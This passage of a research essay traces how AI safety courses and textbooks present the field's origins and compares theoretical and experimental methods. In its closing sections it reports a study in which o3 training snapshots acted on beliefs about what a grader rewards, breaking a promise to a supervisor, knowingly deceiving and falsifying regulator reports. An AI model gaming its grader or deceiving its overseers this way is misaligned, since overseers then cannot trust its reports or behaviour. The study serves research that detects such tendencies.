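Shared terms are good evidence that two groups were in contact. MIRI's drafts from 2014 and Russell's acknowledgement of Omohundro and Bostrom show that the supposed outsiders and a leading figure in academic AI were influencing each other before *Concrete Problems* appeared. By the time davidad wrote, OpenAI had an "alignment team lead". This evidence is hard to reconcile with a machine-learning story in which the earlier writers had no influence on the field.

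The names are much weaker evidence about who did the founding work. Wiener described the problem in 1960 without any of these labels, and Shimodaira published importance weighting more than a decade before Yampolskiy proposed AI safety engineering. A search for the modern names would miss both. It would also pick up people who had adopted a fashionable word for work they were already doing. When OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that language models were "not aligned with their users", the word "aligned" had probably reached them through MIRI. A historian would have to compare the methods to find out whether they had also learned from MIRI how to train a model.

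## Which story do courses and textbooks tell?

Students now learn words like "alignment" in class, usually without hearing where the words came from. Among thirteen courses, syllabuses and books on AI safety, only one, a self-published online book, tells a full founding story. In two others, the teacher briefly says where the field began. The other ten explain the problems and how people work on them, but not who started the field.

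The thirteen materials are well known or easy to find, and come from AI safety organisations, universities and textbook writers. They aren't a representative sample. All are in English, most come from North America or Britain, and courses that publish a syllabus may differ from those that don't. A syllabus also leaves out most of what a lecturer says in class.

### The materials

Leike (2016) wrote the oldest of them, *AI safety syllabus*, for 80,000 Hours two months after *Concrete Problems* appeared. The best-known community course is AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online discussion course that an effective altruism group in Cambridge first ran in 2021. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that grew out of that group, runs its successors. In *AI Alignment* (2023), BlueDot Impact names Richard Ngo as the original designer. The table covers two stages of this course: *Technical AI Safety Reading List*,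 adapted from an early syllabus, and BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, which opens the technical course it offered in January 2026. The last community-run item is *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook by Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) at the French Center for AI Safety.

Roger Grosse taught an alignment course at the University of Toronto in early 2024, and Stanford (2024) offered its introductory course, CS120, that autumn. In 2025, Henderson (2025) taught the seminar *COS 598A* at Princeton, Barak (2025) taught the graduate course *CS 2881R* at Harvard, and Barez (2025) taught *AI Safety and Alignment* at Oxford over five days. The LessWrong post *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* gives the readings for a philosophy course from autumn 2023.

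Dan Hendrycks recorded the lectures for the Center for AI Safety's course on machine-learning safety and wrote the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*. The thirteenth item, *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, is a chapter of the self-published book.

A dash in the table marks a question without a clear answer.

| Material | Founding story | Earliest reading on AI risk or safety | Founders named | Kinds of reading |
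|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike (2016) | One clause: philosophy came first | MIRI's 2014 agenda, among the research agendas | None | Mostly textbooks |
| *Technical AI Safety Reading List* (2021) | None | Yudkowsky: a 2008 post (required), a 2007 essay (optional) | None | 10 of 21 required readings are forum posts, 2 are papers |
| BlueDot Impact, opening unit (2026) | None | A 2019 post by Christiano (optional) | None | Mostly short explainers |
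| Grey and colleagues (2024) | None | – | None | Textbook |
| Grosse, Toronto (2024) | One remark: mostly outside the academic mainstream | – | None | Conference-style papers where possible |
| Stanford (2024) | None | – | None | Mainly technical papers |
| Henderson, Princeton (2025) | None | A 2016 paper on learning what people want | None | Nearly all papers |
| Barak, Harvard (2025) | None | Two 2017 papers on learning rewards | None | Mostly papers and research reports |
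| Barez, Oxford (2025) | None | – | None | – |
| *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)* (2023) | None | Yudkowsky's chapter, drafted in 2006 | None | Papers, book chapters and videos |
| Center for AI Safety course | None | Omohundro on AI drives (optional) | None | Mostly papers |
| *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* | None in its section titles | – | None | Textbook |
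| *Historical Roots (1950–2015)* | Yes, a combined story | Wiener's 1960 article (cited) | Wiener, Good, Leveson, Omohundro, Bostrom | Book chapter |

Some people were involved in more than one course. Barak gave a guest lecture in Henderson's seminar. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, was a guest at both Princeton and Harvard. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was on the programme at Harvard and Oxford, and BlueDot's page *Technical AI Safety* includes his recommendation of its course. Krueger contributed to Leike's syllabus in 2016 and was a guest tutor at Oxford in 2025. The ten materials without a founding story therefore can't be counted as ten independent decisions to leave it out.

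### Where a history does appear

Leike wrote that philosophy "originated the discussion around AI safety", but he didn't say when, and most of his advice concerns other subjects. He recommended textbooks on machine learning, statistics and reinforcement learning, followed by a PhD in a field related to AI. He advised students to become experts in that field first and perhaps turn to safety in their last year or two. For research problems, he recommended *Concrete Problems*, the research priorities by Russell and others, and two MIRI agendas. Nine years before Roytburg and Miller, he was already telling a short version of the combined story, in which philosophers started the discussion but a newcomer should train as a mathematician or a machine-learning researcher.

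Leike also listed 19 research groups where students could apply for internships and PhDs. Nearly all are university departments or company laboratories, and the list includes neither MIRI nor the Future of Humanity Institute. Their omission isn't necessarily a judgement on their work, since MIRI didn't award PhDs and Leike recommended local workshops on its research.

Grosse told his Toronto students that the field had mostly developed outside the academic mainstream. Many of its basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that newcomers would find hard to absorb or evaluate. This account includes no date or founder, but it fits the rationalist story much better than the machine-learning one.

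Grosse's course plan also resembles the history that Burden et al. tell, though he didn't present it as a chronology. The first half dealt with idealised agents, whose behaviour he could often describe precisely, and the second half with language models. He had students present papers on topics that already had a good literature, such as robustness, and lectured on topics that nobody had yet organised for AI researchers.

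Grosse knew of only four earlier regular courses on the subject at major universities, three of them less than six months old. Most of the university courses in the table are therefore among the first of their kind. Their teachers had no standard history of the field to copy, which may be one reason they left out its past.

*Historical Roots* is the only one of the thirteen with a full account, and it starts well before 2000. It traces AI safety to three lines of work. The first is the problem of control, which it credits to Wiener and Good. The second is system-safety engineering, where it cites a 1995 work by Nancy Leveson for the idea that safety belongs to a whole system and can't be secured one component at a time. The third is the philosophy of existential risk, with Omohundro and Bostrom. In its account, *Concrete Problems* then turned these concerns into problems that researchers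 could test.

Including Leveson improves on most versions of the combined story, since safety engineers had long experience with real systems. The author also keeps two of the best-known arguments from the rationalist story, but leaves out Yudkowsky, as well as MIRI and LessWrong, the institution and website around which people discussed those arguments.

The chapter also omits research on adversarial examples and on robots that explore safely, which is the research behind two of the 2016 paper's five problems. The phrase "hand off" is misleading because MIRI published its own machine-learning agenda that summer.

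### How BlueDot's readings changed

*Technical AI Safety Reading List* shows what an early community course looked like. Ten of its 21 required readings are posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, including Yudkowsky's 2008 post on optimisation and the intelligence explosion. Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" is one of only two required papers. *Concrete Problems*, the field's starting point in the machine-learning story, isn't on the list, even as an optional reading.

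The list also only partly fits the rationalist story. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have one required reading each, while Christiano and Evan Hubinger, a younger alignment researcher, wrote or co-wrote eight of the 21. Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with five other people. A student who guessed the founders from the list would probably choose him or Hubinger.

Ngo didn't have time to write much new material, so the course relied on what already existed, and in 2021 much of that was on the forums. The course's high share of forum posts is good evidence of where people had been writing about the subject, but weaker evidence that Ngo preferred posts to papers.

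Later versions gave less space to the older theory. In 2021 students had to read an introduction to "embedded agency", MIRI's work on agents that are part of the world they reason about. By early 2023, according to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, agent foundations had become an alternative to the week on governance. BlueDot's page of November 2026 does not include agent foundations among the main topics of its technical course, which it lists as alignment, interpretability, evaluations, control and scalable oversight.

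Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence also became less prominent. It was required reading in 2021, first as the paper and later that year as a chapter of *Superintelligence*. In *Unit 2* of an intermediate alignment course from BlueDot Impact, an extract from the book is one of twenty optional resources. But *Four Background Claims*, a 2015 essay by Soares of MIRI, is still on the unit's main list.

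The opening unit of the technical course has no reading by Bostrom, Yudkowsky or MIRI. Its six main resources include an explainer on specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, and an article reporting that recent leading models do it. Amodei and colleagues had to use an imaginary cleaning robot to explain this problem in 2016, but by 2026 BlueDot could assign a report about real systems. Their paper helped make the problem a standard topic, but it isn't on this list either.

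Comparing one unit with a whole early syllabus exaggerates the change, because BlueDot now divides its teaching among several courses. The opening unit of its advanced course, also called *Unit 1*, assigns Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" with Christiano's reply and an essay by Steinhardt on how well empirical findings generalise. Christiano and Steinhardt, who both co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, appear here in a continuing argument with Yudkowsky, so students at this level meet him as someone to agree or disagree with rather than as a historical figure.

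BlueDot says that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field". This is its own description, but with that many students, its choice of readings probably reaches more newcomers than that of any single university course. BlueDot also tells software engineers that "the field can feel academic and hard to break into from industry". Less than three years earlier, Grosse had warned students that the field was hard to enter because it had grown up outside academia. Both may be right, since they were advising different people and much research had been published in between.

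### Papers and forum posts

The share of forum posts is an unreliable guide to which tradition a course belongs to, as Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) shows. They asked whether a trained system will pursue the goal its training rewarded or some other goal that happened to produce good results in training. This became known as the inner alignment problem. Outer alignment is the separate problem of rewarding the right thing.

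*Technical AI Safety Reading List* assigns two parts of this work as forum posts, while Henderson lists it among papers for his Princeton seminar. The early list also has two OpenAI blog posts that present research papers. Counting by content instead of by website would raise the number of required papers from two to six and lower the number of forum posts from ten to eight.

The measure can also fail in the other direction. The 2023 philosophy course assigned Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Omohundro's paper on AI drives, a paper by Soares, Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis, and four texts by Bostrom, yet it looks conventionally academic because its readings were papers, book chapters and videos. One commenter on the syllabus complained that nearly all the required reading came "from an LW-ish EA-ish perspective", meaning LessWrong and effective altruism,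 and worried that students wouldn't be able to tell settled facts from the teacher's opinions.

"Nearly all" is too strong, since students also read Daniel Dennett on consciousness, Sheila Jasanoff on risk and responsibility, and a taxonomy of the harms that language models can cause. But the complaint is right about a slant that counting forum posts would miss. Another commenter wanted less material from effective altruism and more on technical alignment.

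*Concrete Problems* was the only reading for week 14, under the heading "Technical AI Alignment". By then students had spent several weeks on superintelligence, goals and the future of humanity. Even without being told, they could easily have concluded from this order that philosophers identified the danger and engineers came later to deal with it.

The course included one work of history, Thomas Moynihan's account of how people came to think about human extinction. It was the only history assigned in any of the courses with a detailed reading list, and its subject is an idea much older than AI safety. The emphasis may have moved a little by spring 2025, when Angelou taught the course at Queens College in New York (*Phil 122*, 2025) and drew several readings from Russell's *Human Compatible* and a collection on the ethics of AI.

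### University courses

Barak decided against the older theory before his Harvard course began. In *Call for suggestions*, he asked LessWrong readers what he should teach. One suggested an overview of agent foundations, especially the question of how an agent can trust a more capable one whose actions it can't predict. Barak answered that such questions were close to his background in computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to compute, but that he planned to keep the course "very empirical". The reader pointed out that Barak hadn't taught cryptography purely empirically.

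So unfamiliarity doesn't explain the gap in his syllabus. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak said that the course would concentrate on measurement and scale, and he repeated the saying that people can't improve what they don't measure. He also works at OpenAI, which he disclosed to students as a possible conflict of interest. But he invited guest lecturers from two independent safety organisations, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, to speak on deception and scheming, which counts against the suspicion that he favours the methods companies use because he works for one.

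Three students, Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang, published notes on the first class of Barak's course. The readings were an essay arguing that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, a study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself and becomes superhuman within a few years. The class discussed the future of AI and hardly mentioned how the study of its dangers began.

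The notes have one passage on the past, which describes three ways people have tried to define alignment: abstract principles such as Asimov's laws of robotics, training a model to have a good character (the example is Anthropic's language model, Claude), and writing a detailed specification of how a model should behave. The passage goes from the science fiction of the 1940s to the chatbots of the 2020s without mentioning Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, Bostrom's book or the agendas of 2016.

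A later class on machines that improve themselves had the same gap. Barak's readings on the intelligence explosion are mostly by economists and forecasters, and none of the dated ones is from before 2017, although Good wrote about the idea in the 1960s. The omission is reasonable if students need the best current estimates of how quickly AI could speed up its own development, but it makes the worry look more recent than it is.

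Barak told LessWrong readers that he wanted to learn from software security, aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. His third class covered buffer overflows and SQL injection, two long-established ways of attacking ordinary software. These subjects don't belong to either founding story, so his students see a different set of predecessors for AI safety.

Henderson's seminar at Princeton opened with an introductory class that had no readings. The second week covered adversarial robustness, with suggested papers on bypassing language models' safety training, and the third covered alignment. Sixteen of the 18 suggested readings on alignment are papers. The oldest, on machines that learn what a person wants by cooperating with that person, appeared in June 2016, the same month as *Concrete Problems*, which isn't on the list. One suggestion for the week on interpretability is a LessWrong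 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist on reading a language model's intermediate predictions.

Stanford's CS120 also relies mainly on technical papers, and one lecture is titled "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype". The only comment on earlier work in the course outline is in its diversity statement. According to the statement, white men in rich countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk in recent decades, so the teachers chose work by a wider range of scholars. The contact it lists for students with concerns is a Professor Barrett, who isn't on the list of lecturers. Someone may have copied the statement from another course, so it may not reflect the Stanford teachers' considered view of their field's history.

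These reading lists may be recent because graduate seminars in machine learning assign recent papers on almost any subject. Henderson's list might look equally new even if everyone agreed on who founded AI safety. Only Barak is on record as turning down older theory, and his reason was about method, not history.

### A review of courses from Tokyo

Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) read public syllabuses from a similar set of courses for *Beyond Prompting*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI. They found a "consistent three-part spine" in the university courses. Students first learn how machine learning and generative models work. They then study safety concepts such as robustness, interpretability and alignment, and finally design tests, analyse failures and propose remedies.

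This pattern doesn't include history. That supports the impression that many courses tell no founding story, but only weakly, because Tan and colleagues weren't looking for one. They compared the courses' level, orientation, teaching methods and amount of technical practice. They also set out to learn how courses teach people to recognise failures, plan evaluations and argue for remedies, so it is unsurprising that evaluation is one of the three parts.

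The sample is small, and Tan and colleagues call it "illustrative rather than exhaustive". Their table has six entries from outside Japan and three from Japan. It is also inconsistent with their text in places. The text describes coding projects in an earlier Princeton seminar that repeat or extend published research, but the table lists only readings, presentations and a final talk, and rates the technical practice as "limited".

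Japan is a useful comparison, since courses there tended to concentrate on ethics and general AI literacy. One at the University of Tokyo covers hiring, law enforcement, health care and social welfare. Its students would probably find neither founding story very relevant, because they study how institutions treat people.

Tan and colleagues then designed their own seven-week course, which 35 students took in 2024. It followed the three-part pattern and included no programming. In a survey at the end, 16 of the 19 students who responded said they had at least somewhat achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety. This result is modest because students judged their own progress and nearly half the class didn't respond.

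One guest lecture was called "Agent Foundations & Corrigibility", and both terms come from MIRI's research. So a Tokyo engineering course focused on evaluating generative AI devoted part of its fourth week to the kind of theory that Barak left out and BlueDot had made optional.

### Textbooks

Neither *AI Safety Atlas* nor Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* lists a chapter on the history of AI safety. Hendrycks's book opens with four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, competition to build AI, failures within organisations, and "rogue" AI systems that people can't control. It covers power-seeking and deception under the last. Its chapter on machine learning has a timeline of the main neural-network designs, but the book has no comparable section on how people came to worry about AI.

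His course for the Center for AI Safety shows more of its sources. The required reading in the first week is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 agenda he helped write, and *Concrete Problems* is optional. The second week covers safety engineering, the field for which *Historical Roots* credits Leveson. Omohundro's paper on AI drives is optional reading in week five, among recent experiments on unexpected behaviour in trained models. This placement presents it as an early contribution to a question that researchers now study empirically.

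Grey and colleagues' *AI Safety Atlas* has nine chapters, from the growing abilities of AI to interpretability. CeSIA's *Definitions*, a section of the same book, defines terms by what they cover. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the objectives people want, while safety also includes misuse and wider social risks. A reader can learn this distinction without learning that people have argued for years over who changed which word.

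The book's introduction quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Turing Award winner, as saying that he can't see a path that guarantees safety. Hinton belongs to neither founding story. The book quotes him because of his standing in AI research, and his support probably matters more to a sceptical newcomer than an accurate account of who raised the problem first. Grey and colleagues also describe AI safety as only now gaining momentum. That is a fair comment on the field's size, but a reader could take it to mean that the work is new.

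Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook, isn't among the thirteen because it is a general textbook, but it now introduces AI's risks much earlier than it once did. Leike recommended the first 17 chapters in 2016, when the third edition was current. That edition discussed the risks, and summarized Yudkowsky's work, in chapter 26, so a student who read only the recommended chapters would have missed the discussion. The fourth edition, from 2020, discusses risks in the opening chapter and has "safety" in the title of a later one. The philosophy course of 2023 assigned that opening chapter in its first three weeks.

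### What students can infer

The oldest reading about the field's problems dates from 2007 in *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, 2016 in Henderson's course, 2017 in Barak's and 2019 in BlueDot's opening unit. None of these teachers claimed that the field began in the year of their oldest reading. They chose the readings for other purposes, but students who have no other account of the field's origins may still use them to date it.

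Assignments also suggest what kind of field AI safety is. Henderson's students debated papers in the role of conference reviewers. One student presented the paper, two defended it and two criticised it. The audience scored it before and after the debate on the scale reviewers use. Henderson asked the critics to name the experiments they thought were missing. This is good training for a machine-learning researcher, but an argument like Omohundro's would do badly in such a debate because it contains no experiments for critics to improve.

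Barak's students began even more practically. Before the first class, they repeated a 2025 study of "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on bad examples in one area makes it behave badly in others. In class, a student named Valerio Pepe showed the reverse. He trained a small language model on 6,000 answers about bioethics, and its alignment score on environmental policy questions rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100. Another copy of the same model did the scoring, so the result needs a better judge. But the students had started with an experiment they could criticise and repeat, much as Amodei and colleagues had hoped people would.

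The older ideas survive in the vocabulary that courses use. Barez's first day at Oxford covered outer and inner alignment, deceptive alignment and scheming. In the afternoon, students studied such failures in grid worlds, simple tests of the kind Leike and colleagues had used in 2017. Much of the early discussion of deceptive alignment took place on the Alignment Forum, and Bostrom's book describes the worry that a machine might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. A course can therefore leave out the rationalist story and still teach many of its ideas, though students are then likely to credit them to whoever wrote the most recent paper.

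This may do little harm. Science students routinely use results without knowing who found them, and someone can test a model for deception without having heard of Yudkowsky. It matters more when students have to judge why a problem is on the syllabus. Deceptive alignment was a theoretical prediction before anyone ran experiments on it, and a student who doesn't know this can't ask how well the prediction has held up.

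Some students will find a history outside courses and textbooks. Siwek became interested in AI safety after reading *The Alignment Problem*, a popular book on machine learning and human values, the summer before she took Barak's course. She and her classmates posted their notes on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's early essays are easy to find.

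## What does each story imply about how the field should do research?

Students who go on to those essays will meet a research method that most of their courses don't teach. Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom describe an ideal agent and work out what a machine that fitted the description would do. The rationalist story supports this method. The machine-learning story supports the one that Barak's and Henderson's students use, which is to start with models they can run, measure how they behave, and then ask how far the results extend.

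### Philosophy and engineering

Jacob Steinhardt knows both ways of working. He argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016, and later wrote a blog series on how to think about the risks of future machine-learning systems. In the opening post, *More Is Different for AI* (2022), he distinguishes between "Engineering" and "Philosophy" approaches.

Engineers, in Steinhardt's sense, draw on existing or past systems and look for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to get worse. Philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems. They accept thought experiments that would be implausible for any current system, such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, and reason about abstractions without knowing many details. The labels describe habits of thought rather than professions, so Omohundro, a computer scientist, counts as a philosopher.

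Engineers and philosophers can agree that a problem matters and still work on different things. Both expect misaligned objectives to become a bigger problem, but engineers cite Facebook's recommender system as evidence, while philosophers cite the argument of *Superintelligence*. Both also care about robustness, but a philosopher may expect more training data to fix the failures of self-driving cars, and worry more about situations in which people couldn't supply the data even in principle.

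Steinhardt reports that committed engineers tend to find the philosophers confused, while committed philosophers think most engineering work matters little for long-term safety. He started out mostly on the engineering side. By 2022 he thought that machine-learning researchers greatly underrated philosophy, that philosophers still underrated data, and that nobody had a single good approach to future risks.

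### The case for idealised agents

Grosse used idealised models, such as an agent that always finds the best plan, to help his Toronto students study risks from something that doesn't yet exist. He told them that real systems would certainly differ from these models in crucial ways, but that people can change an assumption and see whether the conclusion changes.

In the paperclip example, a small penalty for each recount is enough to make the agent stop. Researchers can find this out without building a machine, and the result shows designers which assumption matters.

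This kind of check tests only whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In 2008, for example, Omohundro could not test his premise that real machines would come to resemble ideal agents. A false premise can last for years if nothing happens to contradict it. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the news site Transformer, lists the claim that AIs will be "rational agents" among several unsubstantiated claims that LessWrong has endorsed.

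Some of the field's supporters share this concern. Ben Garfinkel, who made the comparison with aeroplane windows, wants AI safety to keep growing. But the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* quotes an interview in which he said he would want the arguments "much more well analysed" before he felt comfortable urging people to leave other good work for AI safety.

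Steinhardt gives the best reply in his series. He expects some important failures to be absent from every existing system and then to appear too quickly for anyone to study them first. If he is right, people can only reason about such failures before they appear. That is a good reason to do so, but it isn't evidence for any particular conclusion.

### The case for experiments

Experimenters have the opposite problem, because what they learn from the systems they test may not hold for later ones. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt describes four occasions when a quantitative increase led to a qualitative change. In three of them, cheap storage made it practical for computers to learn from data, faster hardware made deep networks practical, and in 2020 a large language model proved able to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained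 it to do so.

His last example, from 2021, is called grokking. Researchers trained networks on small artificial mathematics problems. After 1,000 steps of training, the networks got every training problem right and almost every new problem wrong. After around 100,000 steps, their accuracy on new problems suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect. An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 steps would have been right to report that the network had failed to learn the general rule, but badly wrong to predict that it would still fail with more training.

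Steinhardt concludes that predicting the future only by extending trends is "self-defeating", because one of the trends is that surprises are becoming more common. This trend rests on only four cases, and he admits that selection bias probably affected his list. One reader objected that all his evidence for sudden changes came from the engineering side, and that he hadn't shown that philosophers predicted them any better. Steinhardt answered that he wasn't claiming philosophers did better. He thought most machine-learning researchers would base their predictions 95% on data and 5% on philosophy, and he preferred 70% and 30%.

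Steinhardt also thinks that experimental results carry over to later systems surprisingly well. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013. Researchers then changed how they built and trained networks, at least twice fundamentally, but Steinhardt wrote in 2022 that every neural network he knew of still had the weakness. The main partial remedy, training on such examples, was also the same for all of them. Experiments on the small networks of 2013 had therefore found a weakness that much larger, later models shared.

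Steinhardt compares this with the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that attack bacteria. Many of the group's findings also held for complex organisms, though some colleagues had doubted that anything so simple could teach them much about those. A reader replied that the group already knew a good deal about people, whereas an alien who had studied only bacteria might conclude that humans reproduce by dividing in two. Steinhardt himself notes in the series' *Appendix* that economists, who also study complex systems, have great difficulty generalizing findings from one setting to another. Researchers therefore have to argue case by case how far a result extends.

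The hardest case for experimenters is a machine that is much smarter than they are and tries to deceive them. Steinhardt concedes that nobody could rely on measurements of such a machine. He thinks researchers must steer training so that they never produce one, which means detecting the tendency to deceive while it is still weak. To detect it, they need some idea of what to look for.

In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Jacob Steinhardt gives rough personal estimates of how much he relies on different guides to the future. Current machine learning gets a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2, and nothing else gets more than 0.5. Steinhardt helped to write the central paper of the machine-learning story, yet he gives thought experiments half the weight of current machine learning. By contrast, he estimates that the typical machine-learning researcher has roughly no sympathy for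 the philosophical approach.

### From wireheading to reward-seeking

Researchers have used both methods to study the worry that an AI system will exploit its own measure of success. Theorists first treated this as wireheading, as in Omohundro's example of a chess robot that could raise its win counter without winning games. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues broadened the worry to reward hacking. None of these researchers had a system that could reason about how people were scoring it.

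By 2026 such systems existed. Developers train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, and a program called a grader scores the answers. A model can score well either by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it is doing.

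In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) found a way to separate the two. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult software tests may do so without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeker may behave very well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

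The simplest test for reward-seeking is to tell a model what the grader wants and see what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, describes a case in which a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of text showed that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. But models often suspect that they are being tested, and one appeared loyal to the user only because it reasoned that graders would reward siding with the user.

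Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models (trained them further on new material) to change their beliefs. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 fake documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code, and in another, OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite style. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

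Each measurement needs two copies of a model. One copy learns that the grader G prefers a feature *f* and that another party D prefers its opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that have the feature, then

gap = R(G prefers *f*, D prefers not-*f*) − R(G prefers not-*f*, D prefers *f*)

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero, and one that sides with the grader has a positive gap. For most comparisons the researchers converted the shares to log-odds, because a share near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. A four-point rise multiplies the odds by more than five if it is from 1% to 5%, but by less than 1.2 if it is from 50% to 54%.

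The features were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers tested four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late snapshots, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law. This growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents left out the grader and set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

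The researchers then switched from quotation marks to honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise. OpenAI's leaders always preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
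|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late snapshot wrote "This is explicit deception" in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, the average gap rose during training from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. They also trained three models to please a known party. The method gave mostly correct answers, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to its weak training. If the method is biased towards the grader, the absolute gaps are too large, but that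 wouldn't explain why they grew.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The fake documents could also have changed the models in ways that nobody measured. And because the snapshots had no safety training, the results are weak evidence of how the o3 model that OpenAI released would behave.

Even so, the early writers were right about the central point. A system trained with a score may come to pursue the score instead of what its trainers intended, and its good behaviour doesn't reveal which it is pursuing. Someone who saw only the copy that broke its promise in 9% of runs might have called it honest.

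They could not have known how strong the tendency would be, when it would grow, or what form it would take. Omohundro imagined a robot changing the counter that recorded its wins, whereas these models formed beliefs about what a grader liked and acted on them. His remedy was to define the robot's utility as games actually won, but developers can't simply apply that remedy to a language model because they don't write its goals by hand.

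The experiments also revealed measurement failures that would have been hard to foresee from a definition of an ideal agent. At first the researchers taught each model about only one party's preferences. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leaders supported EU law, and adopted the style. Because of failures like this, the researchers had to set the parties against each other.

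Højmark and colleagues define "reward-seeking" to cover both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The study leaves open which motive a reward-seeking model has. The difference is crucial to Bostrom's argument, because a model that pleases graders only as a means has no reason to continue once they lose power over it. The older theory therefore gives researchers a reason to test for the motive in the next experiment.

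### Which method is more common?

At academic conferences, experiments are far more common. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined all 69,290 main-track papers with a usable abstract from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 to see whether safety research addresses harm to Black people, and found that it hardly ever does. They had language models sort the papers by title and abstract, which also produced a count of research topics.

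The models identified 2,182 safety papers, and 94% of these relied on automated metrics. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. The number of conference papers on agent foundations went from about six to about eight.

Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals and preprints, so their figures exclude anything that appeared only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where theorists often publish. They also exclude work like the reward-seeking study, which came out in 2026 as a preprint and a company blog post. Only 14 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, although Apollo and Redwood both work on the subject. The count is therefore a poor guide to the whole field. Silva and Oduro also define safety narrowly, placing the robustness of ordinary image classifiers under "reliability",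 so much of the early research in the machine-learning story would not qualify.

A survey gives another measure of how far the older theory has spread. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew various terms. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal from 2004. The abstract states that 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but according to the results, 21% knew it well or fairly well.

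More than half of these experts also hardly knew scalable oversight, one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, so their unfamiliarity was not limited to one tradition. They also didn't need the vocabulary to accept the ideas. About 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to Omohundro's conclusion.

Experts who knew the safety terms less well tended to worry less, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. It could equally be that people who are already worried read more about the subject. Field also had participants read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed. This counts somewhat against his explanation, though a short passage is a weak test. Only about 10% of the people he emailed responded. Fewer than a dozen respondents were safety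 researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

### Forums and peer review

The two traditions also publish differently. The rationalist community built its own forums, while machine-learning researchers submit papers to conferences, where other researchers review them before publication. An article in Transformer describes the argument between the two sides and mostly favors outside review. The article discloses that the site's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds much AI safety research.

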